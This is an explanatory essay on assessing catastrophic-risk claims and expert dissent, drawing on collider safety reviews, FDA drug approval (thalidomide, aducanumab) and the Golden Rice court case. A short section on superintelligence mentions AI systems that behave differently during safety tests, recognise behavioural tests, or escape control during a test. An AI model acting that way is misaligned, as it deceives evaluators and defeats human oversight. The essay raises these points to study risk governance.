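Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds this argument convincing because it uses well-established physics. He also points out that the three physicists didn't claim certainty. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, but gave no figure for the risk and recommended further work.

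In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. In Kent's summary, Compton said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes the same interview but gives the odds as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Kent's figure.

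Kent couldn't see how any calculation would produce such a number, so in 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, since Compton never corrected Buck. The number is therefore best treated as one man's reported opinion, not as a risk that the bomb's designers calculated.

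Used as a limit, though, three in a million implies a value judgement. By the formula for the permission threshold, refusing to run the test at any higher risk means treating the end of the world as about 330,000 times worse than going without the test. Compton and his colleagues could make that judgement for everyone because the project was secret, and people who didn't know about the test couldn't object to it.

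### What the Moon's survival shows

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them, but he also mentioned another theoretical possibility, which he called "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), his comment seems to have set off the larger scare.

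Wilczek had mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary atoms. If a negatively charged strangelet were stable enough, it might attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into strange matter and keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) observes that the laboratory had a reason to want a quick answer, because its European competitor CERN might have gained from a delay. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that there was no reason to wait. They argued that a disaster would require four unlikely conditions: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, their most stable form is negatively charged, and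 the collider can make such lumps.

Their second line of defence was the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, and they have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. Suppose each collision has a tiny probability q of making a dangerous strangelet. After N collisions, the Moon's chance of having survived is

e^(−Nq).

The Moon would almost certainly have been destroyed if Nq were 10, but it would have had a 37% chance of surviving if Nq were 1. Its survival therefore rules out only values of q well above 1/N. RHIC would make about 200 billion collisions in ten years, so its risk over that period is at most roughly 200 billion divided by N.

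This bound is extremely low for another feared disaster, in which a collision tips empty space into a different state that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything. The physicists Hut and Rees had estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have happened where we would have noticed the result. Dividing 200 billion by 10⁴⁷ gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Strangelets are harder to rule out. The Moon's surface contains a lot of iron but very little gold, so physicists had to assume that collisions between iron nuclei are similar enough to collisions between gold nuclei. A cosmic ray also hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might break up before it could do damage. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave a strangelet almost at rest. Under Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious assumptions, the Moon's history limits the risk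 only to about one in 100,000.

The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz avoided the speed problem in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of those collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. This argument has a gap too, because a strangelet might decay before reaching a star but still live long enough to do harm on Earth.

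### Kent's objection to the bounds

Both groups at first suggested that these bounds were reassuring enough on their own. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, disagreed. He multiplied each bound by a world population of six billion to get the expected number of deaths if the risk were as high as the bound allowed.

| Bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Highest risk allowed | Expected deaths at that risk |
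|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent argued that no government would allow an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected loss is at least as bad. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population. But anyone who compares small risks of large disasters has to make a similar calculation, and De Rújula's remark includes no alternative.

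In the first version of Jaffe and colleagues' review, the most cautious bound on the risk was only one in 10,000, which the reviewers described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that they had misread what the Moon's survival shows. If RHIC were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon should have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its survival would be extraordinarily unlikely. But if the chance were one in 10,000, the Moon should have met about one, and its survival would be no surprise. The Moon's survival therefore ruled out near-certain destruction, but the reviewers seem to have thought it also ruled out much smaller risks.

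After Kent complained, RHIC's safety reviewers removed the reassuring language from their report and said they would not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. His dissent improved the safety finding without stopping the project. However, Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

Kent's objection doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous, and he accepts that the true risk may be zero. A bound is the highest risk that the evidence fails to exclude. Jaffe and colleagues replied that their case had always rested mainly on theory, and that the odd assumptions critics used to get around the cosmic-ray argument wouldn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the bounds alone were enough.

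Kent also proposed a much stricter standard. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from an accident that kills six billion gives a yearly risk limit of about 10⁻¹⁵. Counting the people who might live during the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

The optimists replied that such a standard ignores the benefits of experiments and would stop many other human activities. Kent thought the first point partly fair, because a discovery might eventually save many lives. He was less impressed by the "asteroid test", which accepts any artificial risk smaller than the chance of a giant asteroid impact, about one in a billion a year. He wrote that an industry killing 10,000 people a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural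 causes.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

By 2008 CERN, near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would reach much higher energies than earlier colliders. By then, advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's earlier assurance that colliders couldn't make black holes, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to produce microscopic black holes.

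CERN's management commissioned a new review from five physicists, four of them from its own theory division. In the resulting *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions planned for the machine's two main detectors. This is equivalent to running the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

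The speed problem came up again. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues dealt with this in stages:

1. Theory predicts that microscopic black holes evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Physicists broadly agree on this but have never observed it directly.
2. If the black holes were stable, most would be electrically charged. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of charged ones by now, and both still exist.
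3. If they were stable *and* neutral, they could pass through the Earth but not through white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. A black hole that could eat the Earth quickly would also have destroyed those stars long before they reached their observed ages.
4. Any black hole that grew too slowly to destroy the stars would take billions of years to harm the Earth.

The German physicist Rainer Plaga looked for a case that this reasoning didn't cover. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, Plaga (2008) described a black hole that radiates very weakly while small, grows to about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second, and then radiates as much energy every second as a 12-megaton bomb. That would be too faint for astronomers to notice inside a white dwarf, but catastrophic on Earth. He argued that the survival of white dwarfs therefore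 didn't prove that the LHC was safe.

In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) pointed out that Plaga had used a formula relating a black hole's mass to its size in ordinary space, although his own scenario required extra dimensions. Using the right formula, they calculated that the black hole would give off about a ten-millionth of a watt, 10²³ times less than he had claimed.

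Plaga replied in a revised version of his paper that the disagreement came from different starting assumptions. He also raised a separate objection, that the lightest black holes might behave unpredictably and escape from white dwarfs, which Giddings and Mangano didn't discuss in their short comment. Even so, they gave him the kind of answer a dissenter should get. They identified the step they thought was wrong and said how much difference it made, without questioning his motives or counting how many physicists disagreed with him.

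None of the critics could stop either machine. Brookhaven and the US government decided whether to run RHIC, and CERN decided whether to run the LHC. Opponents sued, but no court halted the experiments. A judge would have had trouble evaluating the scientists' figures. Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on both the CERN review and the reply to Plaga, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that when a calculated risk is that small, the calculation is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

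### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the risk of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times what the report claimed. With today's population, expected deaths rise from about 8 to about 8,300.

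A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw isn't a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. The strangelet calculation by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that at least one step is wrong.

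Nuclear physicists have made such mistakes when they knew the stakes were high. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted four to eight because they overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

The cosmic-ray argument had a flaw. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, five years after RHIC began running, that people can only observe a planet that has survived. If colliding particles destroyed most planets, the few remaining observers would still see an intact Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier bound of two in a billion. No experiment has ever destroyed the Earth, but this is weak evidence against people who warn about such experiments, because nobody would be alive to report the opposite.

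This episode also shows that the formula's weak point is the risk if the argument fails. A flawed proof of safety doesn't make an experiment dangerous, and here the corrected argument was more reassuring than the original. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could reasonably answer that the risk would be far below 0.15% even if one safety argument failed, because black holes have to overcome several independent obstacles before they can destroy a planet, but neither side can measure that risk.

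The formula also makes Kent's standard very hard to meet. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, an experiment can meet his yearly limit of 10⁻¹⁵ only if the risk given a flaw is below 10⁻¹¹, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would establish that. A panel that adopted both the standard and the formula might refuse every experiment for which anyone had suggested a plausible disaster.

Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that if one fails, another may still hold. In the CERN review, for example, the argument from the survival of dense stars is needed only if Hawking radiation doesn't exist. They also suggest having one team argue for safety while another tries to demonstrate a danger. Kent had made a similar suggestion in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* and described himself as a contributor to the team looking for danger.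 Such a team gives dissenters a role, though not the power to block the decision.

### Whether superintelligence has an equivalent of cosmic rays

In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues proposed that AI companies calculate a similar figure, the "Compton constant", which is the probability that humans would lose control of a superintelligence. The companies would have much less evidence to base their estimates on than the collider physicists did.

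The cosmic-ray argument is so strong because some natural collisions are more energetic than those in the LHC. The most energetic cosmic rays have about a thousand times the energy needed to match an LHC collision. AI developers, by contrast, have only tested systems weaker than the one they want to know about. The nearest natural precedent is the worried forecasters' example of humans and large mammals, but that is a single case, and nobody designed or tested humans to be safe for other species.

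Physicists could also learn from cautious early runs. Ellis and colleagues expected the LHC's first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei to be enough for an initial test of the theory behind their strangelet argument. Developers can likewise release AI in stages and check their predictions at each one. But an AI system, unlike a nucleus, might behave differently during a safety test.

The risk still has to be estimated when there is no natural test. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA of danger without large statistical trials to support them. It argues that because doing nothing is also a choice, people who manage risks often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements.

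Most estimates of AI risk are far from tiny, so the formula of Ord and colleagues barely affects them, but it matters a great deal when an expert gives a very low estimate. Suppose an optimist argues that a new system carries a 0.01% risk, while a panel thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and that the risk would be 5% if it were. The panel's estimate is then about 0.5%, so it should refuse permission if its threshold is 0.1%. The same doubts about a pessimist's 99% estimate would lower it to about 90%, and the panel would still refuse.

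The optimist can answer this with a second argument. If it also has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the two would fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. The panel's estimate then falls to about 0.06%, and the panel should certify. But if both arguments depend on the same behavioural tests, both would fail for a system that can recognise those tests, so the second argument would add almost nothing.

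## Drug approval and the deaths caused by each mistake

Unlike collider physicists, whose worst case was the end of the world, drug regulators can test a product on some patients before everyone gets it. Advocates of AI licensing, including Tegmark, often cite the FDA, the American drug regulator, as their model. The FDA's history gives good reasons to demand evidence before release. But for the deadliest diseases, a wrongful refusal can do more harm than a wrongful approval, so that history doesn't show that warnings should always count for more than complaints about strictness.

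### Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960, a month after joining the FDA, the physician and pharmacologist Frances Kelsey began reviewing an application to sell thalidomide, a German sedative. Doctors in other countries were already prescribing it for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, the drug went on sale in 46 countries, with advertisements that called it completely safe.

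UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that Merrell, the American company behind the application, relied on anecdotes where Kelsey wanted clinical data. The company also claimed that thalidomide had no lethal dose, which Kelsey's husband, another pharmacologist, said was true of no other substance. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, his patients had taken the drug for eight months to two years and complained of tingling in their feet and then their hands, cold extremities and cramps.

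Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage and not told Kelsey. In May she wrote to the company that the burden of proof lay with the applicant. She also asked for proof that the drug didn't harm a fetus. She had no evidence that it did, but an undisclosed side effect was a good reason to wonder what else the application left out. Merrell wanted to address her concerns with a warning label. She rejected the application four times for insufficient data.

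In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide, after doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to babies born with missing or malformed limbs. Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States the following March. By UChicago Medicine's count, about 8,000 such babies were born worldwide, and another 5,000 to 7,000 may have died before birth. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* puts the number of child victims at about 10,000. The FDA identified 17 affected children in the United States.

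In his debate with Ball, Tegmark said thalidomide had caused "over a hundred thousand American babies" to be born without arms or legs, according to Shapira's transcript. That is nearly 6,000 times the FDA's count and at least ten times the worldwide estimates. The true history suits his argument better, because American law already required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, and Kelsey used that law to keep thalidomide off the market.

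Most of the American cases came from a gap in the same law. Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,200 doctors for a supposed clinical trial, and hundreds of pregnant women took it. When the news arrived from Germany, the company wrote to only 37 of those doctors, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* Sherri Chessen, a children's television presenter, took tablets her husband had brought back from England. Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug couldn't protect people from an unsupervised trial or from pills bought abroad. A law that required developers to obtain a certificate before releasing an AI system, but not before using it internally, would have a similar gap.

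The scandal helped a stricter law pass in 1962, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Before then, the agency had 60 days to reject an application, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug. Afterwards, a company needed the agency's approval before selling a new drug, and had to show that the drug was effective as well as safe. Doubt about a drug now counted against the company even if the reviewer was less persistent than Kelsey.

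Kelsey was right about thalidomide, but hers is one case, and people remember it because she was right. A reviewer who rejects every application with thin data will stop the next thalidomide but will also delay some good drugs, and a panel can't estimate how many from her case alone.

### Why regulators fear one mistake more

A regulator commits a type I error by approving a drug that doesn't work, and a type II error by rejecting one that does. For a trial of a given size, reducing the rate of one error raises the rate of the other. An agency could avoid type I errors altogether by rejecting every drug.

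The victims of a bad drug's approval are easier to identify than the victims of a good drug's delay. Someone harmed by an approved drug has a prescription, a doctor who can report the injury, and perhaps a lawyer. When a patient dies because a good drug is still on trial, the cause of death is the disease, and the family may never hear that the drug existed. Public credit is uneven too. Frances Kelsey, who kept thalidomide off the American market, got a medal from President Kennedy and boxes of letters from the public, but an official who approved a useful drug a year early would probably get no such thanks.

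Regulators also discover more of their wrongful approvals than of their wrongful refusals. Once a drug is on sale, thousands of patients take it and its side effects become known, sometimes after years. No more patients take a rejected drug, so nobody finds out that the rejection was a mistake. An agency that reviews its record will therefore probably conclude that it should have been stricter.

Blame can distort a decision even when everyone knows how much harm each mistake does. When the two mistakes are equally bad for the public, an official who expects ten times as much blame for a wrongful approval will behave as though the permission threshold were about 9% instead of 50%. Members of an AI certification panel would have the same incentive, since nobody could name the people a delayed system would have cured. This is a reason to seek out dissent from optimists, because it won't come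 through the usual complaints and lawsuits.

### Choosing the error rate that does least harm

Most drug trials allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that trial designers adopted this kind of standard from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product is much less serious than denying a dying patient a good drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo instead looked for the standard that minimises the expected harm to patients from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones.

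They imagine a trial in which half the patients get the new drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and each possibility has a 50% chance. The trial produces a score, which is the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the amount that chance alone would typically produce. A useless drug scores zero on average. An effective one scores d on average, and d grows with the square root of the number of patients. The passing mark that does least harm is

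d/2 − ln(k)/d,

where k is how many times worse it is to reject an effective drug than to approve a useless one. If the errors are equally bad, ln(k) is zero and the mark lies halfway between the two averages. A deadlier disease means a higher k and so a lower mark.

Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated k from American health statistics for 2010. They rated each disease's severity from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), based on how many people had the disease, how disabling it was and how many it killed. They rated the side effects of treatment at 0.07 on the same scale and used that figure for every disease. For pancreatic cancer, k is therefore about 10 (0.71/0.07). With 1,027 patients in each group, d is about 2.8 and the best passing mark is about 0.6, far below the usual 1.96. For prostate cancer, k is about 0.7, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group, and the best passing mark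 is about 2.25.

The table gives their results for five diseases. The permission threshold is calculated from their severity figures, using the same formula as for the nine-member panel. Here the threshold applies to the probability that the drug is useless.

| Disease | Severity | Permission threshold | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 91% | 27.9% |
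| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 88% | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 72% | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 42% | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 42% | 1.2% |

In the final version of the paper, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These figures would support an expert's complaint that the usual 2.5% is needlessly strict for pancreatic cancer, and also a warning that it is too lax for prostate cancer.

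A commentary published by FEE, a free-market foundation, cites the paper as evidence that the FDA is often dramatically too conservative and only occasionally a little too aggressive. That is fair if we count diseases, because the best error rate is above the usual 2.5% for 20 of the 25 that Montazerhodjat and Lo examined. But the other five, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease, account for about three-quarters of all the cases in the table. For most of those patients, the best standard under the model is stricter than the usual one.

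Montazerhodjat and Lo also include the harm from delay in their model. A bigger trial is more reliable but takes longer, and everyone outside it goes without the drug until it ends. For each patient added to each group, they count a loss equal to 0.004% of the harm from rejecting an effective drug altogether. If the drug works, the delay from the pancreatic cancer trial causes about 4% of that harm, equivalent to the complete loss of health of about 660 patients. For the prostate cancer trial, the loss is about 10%, equivalent to nearly 18,000 patients, because the disease is milder but far more common.

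These estimates of delay are rough. The model uses the same 0.004% for every disease, although researchers can recruit diabetics much faster than people with a rare cancer. It also assumes that an effective drug would relieve the disease's whole burden, even though it sets the drug's average effect at only an eighth of the normal variation between patients. If an effective pancreatic cancer drug would relieve only a tenth of the burden, the same formula gives a best error rate of about 4%.

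The assumed chance that the drug works matters just as much. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that increasing it from 50% to 60% would raise the best error rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. Putting lower chances into their formula gives about 11% if three drugs in ten work and about 4% if one in ten does. Someone who thinks most new drugs don't work can accept all the model's estimates of harm and still end up close to the usual standard.

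Lo and Montazerhodjat later worked with two other researchers on a version for cancer, described in American Pharmaceutical Review's *Statistical Approach to Clinical Trials may Accelerate Cancer Drug Development Process*. It deals with several of these problems by giving a drug a 35% chance of working, assuming that an effective one lengthens a late-stage patient's remaining life by about 30%, and counting the months that a trial takes. It still recommends 26.6% for late-stage pancreatic cancer. It also recommends 23.3% for late-stage prostate cancer, so the right standard for one disease may depend heavily on which patients would take the drug. Another team's model, reported by UCLA Anderson Review, recommends 6.3% for HIV drugs, more than twice Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2.8%. The case for a lenient standard in terminal illness looks solid, though the exact percentages look unreliable.

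Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients, perhaps joined by carers, doctors, drug executives and others, should help estimate how bad each error is. The board would only advise FDA officials, who would make every decision so that no group could manipulate the process. A similar board could tell an AI certification panel how much a year's delay would matter to someone with motor neurone disease.

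### One trial instead of two

The usual 2.5% applies to a single trial, and the FDA has historically relied on two. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) calculate that one trial would pass 250 of every 10,000 useless drugs, while two would pass six. Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, the head of its centre for biological products, announced in February 2026 that the agency would require one trial by default. Companies must also submit confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work showing how the drug acts or results from a related disease.

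Six in 10,000 is a much lower error rate than Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend for any of their 25 diseases. Requiring a second trial also screens out good drugs. If each trial has a 90% chance of recognising an effective drug, one in ten effective drugs will fail a single trial, and nearly one in five will fail at least one of two. Optimists therefore had a decent case against the old default of two trials. The change may be smaller than it sounds, though, because more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one main trial behind them, according to BioPharma Dive.

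Prasad and Makary also argue that two badly designed trials give false assurance. They are right, and experts who share a blind spot pose the same problem. The figure of six in 10,000 assumes that the two trials go wrong independently, but if both compare a drug with the same outdated treatment, they may mislead in the same way. One badly designed trial is no better, though, so the argument supports stricter checks on design more than it supports fewer trials.

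Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy. Patricia Zettler, an expert on FDA law, told STAT that critics already thought the agency too often approved drugs on one trial. Other legal experts weren't sure that the agency could ignore the two-trial standard altogether. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* adds the complaint that the policy conflicts with recent rejections in which the FDA asked for more evidence.

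In January 2026 the FDA also issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers already knew. The model is sensitive to the chance that a drug works, and these methods could help with that because a company would have to state and defend its starting assumptions. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the draft allows prior knowledge to be used but also calls for closer scrutiny of the design before the trial begins. An AI panel could similarly let a developer use prior evidence of safety, provided that the developer says in advance how much weight that evidence will carry.

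### Aducanumab

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows what happens when nearly all the outside experts object but their advice isn't binding. Biogen ran two large trials. EMERGE suggested that the drug slowed the disease, and ENGAGE didn't. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers about the evidence. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* and a Biogen press release, reposted in Belegger.nl's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2020), give the votes.

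| Question to the advisers | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is EMERGE, viewed without regard to ENGAGE, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier study, PRIME, provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the results, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

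The FDA's staff were also divided. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that the agency's statistical review was critical and its neurology review was glowing. The advisers also complained about the wording of the questions. The agency and Biogen had written a joint briefing document, and some members found it hard to tell the regulator's view from the company's, according to *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020). A panel can't properly weigh a dissent among the agency's staff if the applicant has helped to write the summary.

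The advisers had good reason not to set ENGAGE aside. Suppose that a trial has a 90% chance of succeeding if the drug works and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. A success multiplies the odds that the drug works by 36, and a failure divides them by almost ten, so one of each leaves the odds about 3.7 times as high as before. If the drug had an even chance of working at the start, it now has a 79% chance. The combined result is encouraging, but it is far weaker evidence than EMERGE alone would have been.

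The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2021, through a procedure called accelerated approval. According to Newser, it relied on the drug's ability to reduce amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, rather than on proof that patients did better. The advisers had voted on a similar question, and it was the only one on which none of them voted no.

Three advisers resigned within days. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history" in a letter quoted in Fierce Biotech's *Harvard's Kesselheim quits AdComm over FDA's Aduhelm approval*. That March, he and two other advisers had already argued in a medical journal that there was no persuasive evidence for approval, according to Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab*. The neurologist David Knopman,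 who also resigned, had not voted because he had been an investigator in the trials. His objection deserves particular attention, as does a warning from an AI company's employee.

The FDA replied that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval*. It also reports that ten of the eleven advisers voted against approval, but they were asked about the evidence, and someone could agree with them and still want to approve the drug. Under Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures for Alzheimer's, approval is the better choice unless the drug has more than a 72% chance of being useless, and in the example above that chance is 21%. But those figures treat an effective drug as a cure. If an effective drug would relieve only a tenth of the disease's burden, the threshold drops to about 20%, just below the 21% in the example,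 and the FDA should refuse approval.

So the advisers' nearly unanimous view of the evidence didn't settle the decision, and the FDA was entitled to weigh the consequences for itself. But it should have consulted them again before changing the grounds for approval. The neurologist Joel Perlmutter gave its failure to do so as his reason for resigning. An agency that overrules its experts should at least tell them which of their claims it rejects, or that it accepts them all but gives more weight to the benefits, and let them respond.

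Biogen took aducanumab off the market in early 2024 and planned to stop supplying existing patients that November. The company cited financial concerns, according to an update to *Aducanumab Setback?* (Gutis, 2020), so the withdrawal doesn't prove that the advisers were right about whether the drug worked.

### No clinical trial for superintelligence

The FDA makes dozens of similar decisions a year. When it approves a useless drug, some patients suffer, but the agency can withdraw the drug and the next decision goes ahead. An error rate of 27.9% can be sensible when losses from one decision don't prevent gains from the others. A catastrophe from superintelligence could prevent all later gains. If 49 systems a year each had an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the first year would be 39%.

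Drug trials also limit the harm. If a drug in a trial starts killing people, doctors can stop giving it, and only the participants have been exposed. A superintelligence that escaped control during a test could harm everyone else too. Kelsey's delay was so valuable partly because it gave the United States time to learn from what thalidomide was doing to thousands of families abroad in 1961. If a superintelligence caused human extinction, no country would be left to learn from it.

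Regulators can sometimes assess a treatment without testing it on a large group of patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance on individualised therapies that the FDA published in February 2026. Such a therapy may suit only a handful of people, so its developers must rely on understanding what causes the disease and how the treatment corrects it. Developers of superintelligence might hope to do the same, but they would have to understand why their system behaves as it does about as well as a geneticist understands a single faulty gene. Without that understanding, the panel would have neither a known mechanism nor a trial on which to base its decision.

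The lenient standard for pancreatic cancer also depends on who takes the risk. The patients a bad drug might harm are the same people who would die without a good one, and each can decline it. Medicine doesn't always meet this condition, since the worst victims of thalidomide were children whose mothers had taken it. Nobody could decline the risk from superintelligence. A dying woman may reasonably accept a 10% chance that a treatment will kill her, but her neighbours haven't agreed to run that risk for her sake. A panel would have to consider what the neighbours stand to lose, and also that some of them are ill and would want the treatment too.

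## Golden Rice and approvals blocked for lack of consensus

In 2024 a Philippine court revoked the developers' permit for Golden Rice, a crop meant to prevent blindness and death among poor children, because experts disagreed about its safety. The court did not find that the rice had hurt anyone. This is a harder problem for the developers than failing to convince the FDA, after which a company can run another trial. The ruling is the best real-world evidence that requiring consensus can give one side a veto, although much of the rice's long delay before then had other causes.

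### A crop for vitamin A deficiency

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the human body turns into vitamin A, but not in the grain that people eat. Scientists added genes to Golden Rice that make the grain produce it too, turning the grain yellow. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* cites World Health Organization data showing that vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within 12 months. That would be up to 250,000 deaths a year, though no single crop could prevent them all.

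The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, developed Golden Rice with the International Rice Research Institute and applied to the country's regulators in February 2017. The regulators approved it as food in December 2019 and for commercial growing in July 2021. No other country had allowed farmers to grow it, though regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had judged it safe to eat. Ong (2024), the judge who wrote the later ruling, records the Philippine government's estimate that the rice could supply up to 30% to 50% of a person's daily vitamin A needs.

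Fourteen opponents, including Greenpeace and the Filipino farmers' network MASIPAG, went to court in October 2022. They feared that pollen and stray seeds would contaminate traditional varieties, and that organic farmers with contaminated fields would lose their certificates. They also argued that the rice was unnecessary and wouldn't work. One of their experts said a person would have to eat 20 kilograms of it a day to get enough vitamin A. If the government's figure is right, two or three times a normal day's rice would be enough. Feeding trials could show which estimate is closer, so the question was answerable despite the disagreement.

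### The 2024 ruling

The opponents asked for a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine legal remedy for environmental damage that threatens people in at least two cities or provinces. The Supreme Court issued the writ in April 2023 and told the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence. The case also covered Bt eggplant, which makes a bacterial protein that kills a common pest.

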